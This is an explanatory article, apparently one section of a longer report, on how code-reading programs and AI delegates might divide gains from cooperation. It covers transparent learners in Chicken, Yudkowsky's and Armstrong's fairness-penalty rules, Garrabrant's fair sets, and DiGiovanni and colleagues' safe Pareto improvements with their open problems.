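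Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, trained pairs of learners that could predict each other's actions. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, each learner sometimes had to act without predicting, at least one time in 1,000. Ordinary learners, which adjust as if the opponent will stay the same, ended up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Opponent-aware learners, which account for how their own adjustments will change the opponent's next one, reached nearly full cooperation. Their final payoffs were 29.2 for the better-off learner and 28.7 for the other, where mutual cooperation pays 30.

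In Hutter's version of Chicken, two players who swerve get 30 each. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, each loses 30. When ordinary learners played, one always went straight and the other always swerved, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which one swerved.

With opponent-aware learners, the winner depended on a setting of the algorithm, the size of the learning step that it assumes the opponent will take. The table gives the average payoff of the learner named in the row, for one of the two algorithms that Hutter tested:

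| Assumed step | Opponent assumes 1 | Opponent assumes 3 | Opponent assumes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

Looking further ahead did not always help, since a learner that assumed a step of 10 got almost nothing against one that assumed 1. An assumed step of 3 did well against all the settings. But if both principals chose 3, each averaged only about 21, while each would have got 30 if both learners had swerved. Both learners could end up going straight when the algorithms were simplified and the assumed steps were large.

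Transparency and learning solved the Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments because both learners were converging on the same outcome. In Chicken, the split depended on how the two algorithms fared against each other, so the principals faced another bargaining problem over which learner to submit.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have agents that read each other's code divide a surplus in a bargaining game, or in any game with unequal positions. The closest is Glass's tournament, whose players are short texts in ordinary English. A language model reads both texts and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally with the second or keeps it all. Every pair of texts plays in both roles. Players can share only equally, so the size of a share cannot vary.

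Programs can still disagree about whom to punish. One, Cooperation coalition, takes everything from players who share even with those who always take. Another, Chivalry, takes everything from players who would exploit someone who always shares. Each therefore punishes the other, although both would share with cooperative players.

Glass simulated a population in which texts that earned more became more common. With strong selection, 79.6 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixes led to a population that included Cooperation coalition and almost no unconditional sharers. The other 20.4 per cent led to a population in which Chivalry protected unconditional sharers. Total payoffs in the two populations differed by only 0.3 per cent. Even with the split fixed in advance, the starting mix determined which standard of cooperation survived.

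*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game with unequal positions and several efficient splits. The first player can invest, and the second can then share the returns or keep them. Sharing gives each player 10, while keeping gives the first player 0 and the second 20. If the second player shares only some of the time, any split from (10, 10) to (4, 16) is possible. Six language models played this game and three other dilemmas. They consistently defected when they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation, and cooperated most when they could sign contracts or delegate to a mediator. Evolutionary pressure increased cooperation further. But the models did not read each other's code, and the study was designed to compare ways of sustaining cooperation, not ways of dividing its gains.

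Some evidence suggests that language models also do poorly in games with rival efficient outcomes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people, cites work in which GPT-4 and other models did worse than human players in the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as Demski's choice between two pubs. In the same work, the models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest.

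## How much can programs that aim at different splits still secure?

If neither history nor convention leads two principals to the same split, their programs will aim at different ones, and the payoffs will depend on how the programs handle the disagreement. For example, the two assistants arranging a meeting are playing what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game, in which A prefers slot 1 and B prefers slot 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

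| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players can reasonably insist on their favourite slot and end up with nothing, even if neither is very confident that the other will give way. Suppose A thinks that B will submit a flexible program with probability *p*, and "always slot 2" otherwise. The flexible program picks slot 1 if A insists on it and slot 2 if not. If A submits "always slot 1", A gets 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one, an average of 3*p*. If A submits "always slot 2", A gets 1 either way. A should therefore insist on slot 1 whenever *p* is more than 1/3. If B thinks the same way about A and *p* is 1/2, each expects 1.5 from insisting, but both insist and the meeting doesn't take place.

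DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. Each program is the best choice given its principal's beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong.

Using a program that backs down when demands clash may not solve the problem, as DiGiovanni (2026) explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A player who can read that the other program will back down has a reason to demand more, just as the chance of meeting a flexible program led A to insist. A good remedy has to make clashes less harmful without rewarding the player who demands more.

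Some clashes come from what Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. Both players want to cooperate, but they rank the cooperative outcomes by different standards, such as the largest total payoff or the most equal division. Each may then see an offer that is fair by the other's standard as an attempt at exploitation.

### Accepting unfair terms at a price

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for such players to cooperate partially. His example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example, except that mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1. Four rounds of mutual cooperation give (12, 12), and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

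Suppose A considers (12, 12) fair, but B's program will cooperate in only three rounds while A cooperates in all four. Accepting would give (9, 14), which is one point more for A than mutual defection. But if A's program is known to accept, B has no reason to offer anything better, so Yudkowsky thinks A should refuse.

A could still accept (10, 11). Both programs would get less than the 12 that A considers fair, so B would gain nothing by holding out for more. B may believe that A deserved about 11, and can accept (10, 11) for the same reason. Both get more than 8. Under this rule, each program accepts a deal worse than the one it considers fair only if the other program also does worse than it would under that fair deal.

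A program can apply this rule with a list of outcomes that get worse for both players. Yudkowsky's example starts at (100, 100) and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). The other program has its own list, which starts from the outcome it treats as fair, and the two look for an outcome that both accept. Each list should stop before the terms become too lopsided, and the programs fall back on mutual defection if no outcome is acceptable to both.

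In the running example, suppose A considers (3, 3) fair and B considers (2, 3.67) fair. Two copy-checking programs with these targets would defect and get 1 each. Now let each program charge a penalty of 0.1:

- For every point by which A falls short of 3, A's program requires B to fall short of 3 by at least 0.1.
- For every point by which B falls short of 3.67, B's program requires A to fall short of 2 by at least 0.1.

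The best outcome that meets both conditions is about (1.92, 2.89). B would have got 3, or 0.11 more, by adopting A's standard, and A would have got 2, or 0.08 more, by adopting B's. If B had instead claimed that (1.5, 4) was fair, the outcome would have been (1.38, 2.84), which is even worse for B. The method reduces how much the programs lose by disagreeing, but it doesn't determine whose standard should prevail.

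The penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer who wants paperclips at an unfairly low price. Selling the buyer only half as many at that price is no penalty if another seller will supply the other half at the same price.

### Accepting an unfair offer only some of the time

The same idea works for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose B's program offers only (2, 3.67), and A's program accepts it with probability *r*. Both programs see the same random number, so they both defect when A refuses. B's expected payoff is 1 + 2.67*r*. As long as *r* is below 0.75, this is less than the 3 that A considers fair. If A accepts 70 per cent of the time, the expected payoffs are 2.87 for B and 1.70 for A. A thus keeps most of the surplus that always refusing would destroy, and B still does worse than by offering (3, 3).

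The more B asks for, the less often A can accept. A can accept at most 67 per cent of the time if B asks for 4, and at most 61 per cent if B asks for 4.30.

This rule also weakens the advantage of publishing first. The first mover in the earlier example claimed 4.30 and left the other player 1.05. If the second player will accept those terms only 60 per cent of the time, the first mover expects 2.98 and would do better by offering (3, 3). But if the first mover doesn't know about this policy before publishing, it may publish the greedy program anyway, and both players will sometimes get only 1.

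### How large should the penalty be?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty and giving each player the payoff that the *other* player considers fair for it. In the running example, B thinks A should get 2 and A thinks B should get 3, so the outcome is (2, 3). Both players prefer this to (1.92, 2.89). Neither can gain by exaggerating, because a player's own standard affects only what the other gets.

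Another commenter objected that this also gives players no reason *not* to exaggerate. If B claimed that (1.5, 4) was fair, B would still get 3 while A fell from 2 to 1.5. The commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever hurts the other player most when their own payoff is unaffected. Even a tiny penalty would deter them. Others pointed out that a player could threaten to lower the other's payoff, since doing so would not reduce their own.

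Yudkowsky was also concerned about a mixed population in which some players accept exploitative terms. Suppose some of the players B might meet will accept (2, 3.67) if B asks for it and (3, 3) if B doesn't, while everyone else considers (3, 3) fair and applies the penalty. The table shows what happens when B asks for (2, 3.67) and both sides use the same penalty.

| Penalty per point | Outcome when A considers (3, 3) fair | Share of exploitable players above which B gains by asking for 3.67 |
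|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.92, 2.89 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.22, 2.11 | 57% |

A larger penalty protects better against exaggeration but increases the losses from honest disagreements. Stastny and colleagues describe a trade-off between flexibility and exploitability, which here comes down to choosing a single number, the size of the penalty.

### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which that player is not exploited by its own standard. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits someone else. The procedure picks an outcome in every player's fair set that no other such outcome improves on for everyone.

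The overlap could be empty if the fair sets were arbitrary, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the other players do, a player must have some response it considers fair, and these responses must not jump as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then ensures that at least one outcome is in every player's set.

Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the overlap contains the outcomes in which both cooperate equally often. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

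In the next example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each applies a penalty of 0.1 for every point by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. In the best outcome in the overlap, both players cooperate about 77 per cent of the time and get 0.77 each. Even with incompatible standards, they therefore secure more than three quarters of what they could have had.

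Fair sets can also leave the division open. In a third example, the first player always cooperates and considers every outcome where it does so fair, while the second objects only to getting less than the first. Both then accept any outcome between full cooperation, where each gets 1, and the outcome where the second player always defects, where the second gets 2 and the first gets −1. All of these outcomes are efficient, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

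These proposals assume that each player already has a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky calls this standard "magical", since payoffs have no common scale. The proposals also work less well as the players' standards move apart. In the Scheduling Game, suppose each player considers only its own favourite slot fair. Each therefore thinks the other should get 1. Under Armstrong's rule, both get 1, which is what they would get by meeting at slot 3.

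### Improving on whatever would have happened

Another approach is to leave the players' demands unchanged and make failure to agree less harmful. Suppose countries A and B send delegates to negotiate over territory worth 1. If the talks fail, they go to war, which A would win with probability 0.6 and which lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War therefore gives A 0.5 and B 0.3 on average. The countries could instead agree that if the talks fail, they will hold a lottery that gives A the territory with probability 0.6 and B the territory otherwise. The lottery gives them 0.6 and 0.4 on average, so each gains 0.1 by avoiding the war.

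This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to all players' programs that leaves no one worse off, whatever the original programs were. The countries don't have to predict how the talks will go, because the lottery changes nothing if the delegates agree and benefits both countries if they don't.

The delegates have to bargain as though failure still meant war. If they bargained more aggressively because failure was now less harmful, one country could lose more in the talks than it gained from the lottery.

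Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play a game. The players jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the available actions, and to value the outcomes differently than the players do. For example, two countries that want the same desert could have their representatives press their claims without armies, but treat a clash of claims as if it were a war. The representatives would then make the same demands as before, and nobody would have to fight. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

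Later work extends this reasoning to other kinds of commitment and choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can verify afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone choosing which game a group will play, and compare games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond, without predicting which equilibrium the group will reach.

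Players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it is another dispute over how to divide a surplus. In the territorial dispute, B would prefer a lottery with equal chances. That would give each country 0.5, which is no worse than war for A and 0.2 better for B. If A will accept only the 60:40 lottery and B only the 50:50 one, they go to war.

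### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how programs could carry out such improvements without a prior agreement between their principals. A renegotiation program contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
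3. It applies its own rule and the other program's rule to that outcome. Each rule must name an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the rules name the same outcome, it plays its part of that outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose the default programs are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0.

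A player has little reason not to add such a rule. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or if its rule specifies a different outcome, the default programs determine the result. If the rules match, both players do at least as well as they would under the defaults. The argument assumes that nobody treats a program worse merely because it can renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players who renegotiate whenever doing so leaves them no worse off will always use programs of this kind.

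But the two rules have to match. If A's rule replaces a missed meeting with slot 1 and B's replaces it with slot 2, the players still get nothing.

### Offering a set of outcomes

As with the lists of targets described earlier, the programs don't need to match exactly if each offers a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands. From here on, we assume that the players can use lotteries over the slots, so payoffs such as (2, 2) are also possible.

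Suppose A offers every outcome that gives B at most 1. These include (1, 1) and A's favourite, (3, 1). If B offers every outcome that gives A at most 1, the best outcome in the overlap is (1, 1). If B is more generous and also offers (3, 1), A can get 3. Offering a large set thus protects A against a stubborn opponent and still allows a better result against a generous one.

When each set limits the other player's payoff, the result resembles Armstrong's rule. In the running example, if A's program allows B at most 3 and B's program allows A at most 2, they can settle on (2, 3).

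A player may still hesitate to add outcomes to its set. Suppose the programs would otherwise have settled on (1.5, 0.9), and A adds (1, 1). The selection rule might now choose (1, 1), which would lower A's payoff by half a point. Letting each program's set depend on the set the other program offers solves this problem, because A's program can then add (1, 1) only against opponents where this helps.

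### A minimum that both players can secure

Some additions can help a player but never hurt it, as long as the other player doesn't punish them. To find these additions, DiGiovanni and colleagues start with each player's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes of the base game. They call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin. In the Scheduling Game, it is 1 for each player.

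A's program first works out what outcome the two programs would otherwise reach. It then adds every outcome that meets two conditions:

- B gets the same as before, or B's worst efficient payoff if that is higher.
- A gets at least as much as before, and at least A's own worst efficient payoff.

If the programs would otherwise have reached (0, 0), A adds the outcomes that give B exactly 1 and A between 1 and 3, and B adds those that give A exactly 1 and B between 1 and 3. Both now offer (1, 1), so the players can no longer end up with nothing. If the programs would otherwise have reached (1.5, 0.9), both add (1.5, 1), and A keeps its 1.5.

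To see why adding these outcomes can't hurt A, suppose for now that B's program leaves its own set unchanged:

1. If B's set contains none of the new outcomes, the overlap stays the same and so does the result.
2. If B's set contains some of them, the overlap now includes outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the old result.
3. The selection rule must not respond to such an addition by choosing something worse for either player. DiGiovanni and colleagues call a rule with this property transitive.
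4. A therefore does at least as well as before in both cases.

The same argument applies to B. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the following theorem, which also holds for more than two players:

When a subjective equilibrium gives some player less than its worst efficient payoff, every player can add these outcomes to its set. The new programs are also a subjective equilibrium, and they give every player at least its worst efficient payoff.

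The players don't need to agree on a fair split or predict each other correctly. Rabin had proved a similar result for players who talk before they play, but only if they know each other's strategies.

The theorem does make assumptions about what players believe:

- A program that never renegotiates treats a renegotiation program the same way as it would treat that program's default.
- If A adds the outcomes described above, B's program will not remove anything from its set in response. The only outcomes it might add are ones that A has also added.

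The second assumption matters most. The argument for it is that B gains nothing by punishing A for an addition that can only help B.

Players must also choose their programs independently and be able to read each other's code. The theorem shows only that adding the outcomes is no worse for a player than leaving them out, so the players are sure to get the minimum only if they choose the larger set when they expect both sets to do equally well.

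### Why the minimum cannot be higher

Even if (1, 1) is safe, a player may have no reason to offer (2, 2) as well. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B's program will accept any outcome, including (3, 1), and thinks that it will otherwise allow A at most 1. If A allows B at most 1, A expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If A also offers (2, 2), the selection rule may choose it when B's program accepts any outcome, and A would then get 2 instead of 3. If B's program allows A at most 1, A gets 1 either way, so A has nothing to gain from the larger offer.

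If B has the same beliefs about A, each player allows the other at most 1 and they end up at (1, 1), although each expected 2.8. So no theorem that applies to all such beliefs can guarantee either player more than 1.

An offer that gives B more than its worst efficient payoff also changes B's incentives. B has no reason to exclude (3, 1) if A accepts only outcomes that give B at most 1. But if A also accepts (2, 2), B can exclude (3, 1) and get 2, so the theorem's second assumption would be implausible for larger offers.

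Further rounds of renegotiation don't remove the problem, even if every round must make both players better off. Suppose each player expects the other to offer more in each round, and to offer almost everything in the last. Each then makes only the smallest concessions needed to keep the process going. If both concede 0.01 in each of ten rounds, they finish at (1.1, 1.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum.

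### Who chooses the selection rule?

Choosing the selection rule seems to bring back the original dispute. If the sets overlap at both (3, 1) and (1, 3), A would prefer a rule that picks the first and B one that picks the second.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue in an appendix that players have no reason to disagree about the rule, because they can get the same results under any rule by changing their sets. Suppose the players adopt a rule that always favours B. A can exclude every outcome that gives B more than 1 from its set, which leaves (3, 1) as the best outcome for both in the overlap. More generally, the players can reproduce any result of one rule under another if both narrow their sets to that outcome.

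The appendix describes a procedure for choosing the rule. Each player submits a list of the programs it will use under each possible rule. One player names a rule, and the others say in turn whether they accept it. If they all accept, the programs for that rule run. Otherwise, the default programs run. A player who expects the same results under every rule has no reason to refuse.

This turns the dispute over the rule into a dispute over which sets to offer. The theorem limits how badly that dispute can end, since it applies to every transitive rule. But the argument proves only that the same outcomes are *possible* under every rule. It is a further assumption that the players expect them to be as *likely* under one rule as under another. If B's principal expected A to leave its set unchanged under a rule that favours B, the principal would still have a reason to argue for that rule.

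### What the minimum is worth

The minimum is valuable when failing to agree would be worse than giving in completely. The table compares the two in several games, most of them from earlier sections. Each number is the payoff to each player.

| Game | If the players fail to agree | Worst efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 |
| Two friends choosing a pub | 2 | 10 |
| Hutter's version of Chicken | −30 | 0 |
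| Dividing 100, with a war that costs each side 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Dividing 100, with nothing for either side if they disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (running example) | 1 | 0 |

The friends benefit most relative to what is at stake. The theorem guarantees each at least 10, half the most either could get.

When players divide a fixed sum, the worst efficient outcome for each is to give the other everything. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two nations that can share territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50. With the theorem, they avoid the war, but neither is guaranteed any of the territory. If disagreement left both with nothing, the theorem would not improve on it. The theorem also adds nothing in the dispute over the lottery, because war gave the two countries 0.5 and 0.3,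 more than the 0 each would get by surrendering the territory.

In the running example, the minimum is 0 for each player, because (0, 5) and (5, 0) are both efficient. This is less than the players get from mutual defection. Excluding outcomes that are not individually rational raises the minimum to 1, which mismatched programs get anyway. Programs that aim at (3, 3) and (2, 3.67) may still renegotiate to something like (2, 3), but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

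The theorem thus protects players against disasters, such as a nuclear war that both sides would give up anything to avoid, but it helps much less when disagreement would only waste an opportunity.

### Does a safety net encourage higher demands?

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda reports a flaw that the researcher Lukas Finnveden found in the argument. The extended program makes its fallback offer to any program that offers sets in the same way, however aggressively that program bargains. Suppose A and B would otherwise have settled on (2, 2), but B considers holding out for (1, 3). If A refused, B could get 0 without the fallback, but at worst 1 with it. B may therefore have a reason to narrow its set in response to A's offer, which the theorem assumes B will not do. A could offer the fallback only if B does not bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this will probably work but has not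 yet confirmed it formally.

B might also ignore the details of A's program and bargain harder against everyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, perhaps because B fears that responding to finer details would make B exploitable. A would then have a reason not to use safe Pareto improvements.

Another open question is whether the results still hold when one player can commit first and influence what the other does. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument does not depend on simultaneous choice, but this needs checking.

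The programs must also be able to verify what each would have done against a different opponent. Otherwise, A cannot tell whether B's program is demanding more because A offered a fallback. A surrogate goal might avoid this difficulty. A player gives its AI system a new goal that the player doesn't otherwise care about, and the system responds to threats against it as it would to threats against the original goal. If the new goal is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat does the player no real harm. The opponent would only have to verify that the system has the new goal.

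Even if the programs don't change their demands, the principals may choose more demanding programs because they expect to lose little if the programs fail to agree. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. In the Scheduling Game, A originally had a reason to insist on slot 1 only if B was more than one-third likely to give way. If slot 3 replaces every missed meeting, A gets at least 1 by insisting and at most 1 by asking for slot 2. A then has a reason to insist if there is any chance that B will give way.

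The same is true for B, so both insist and each gets 1. This is better than the 0.75 each would average by randomising in equilibrium without the fallback, where each insists three-quarters of the time. But two players who would otherwise have met at slot 1 or slot 2 now get 2 points between them instead of 4.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, a later post (2026) describes this incentive as one of three obstacles that could stop players from using safe Pareto improvements. The others are the selection problem and the possibility that refusing to take part signals aggressiveness.

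DiGiovanni suggests two conditions that players might require of each other before they take part. Under participation independence, A's demands must be the same as if B had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, they must be the same as if A had known in advance that B would not take part. A meets only the first condition if it demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that B would refuse. The same is true of a player in the Scheduling Game who insists on slot 1 against every opponent, but only because it expects most of them to accept slot 3 as a fallback. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition players should require.
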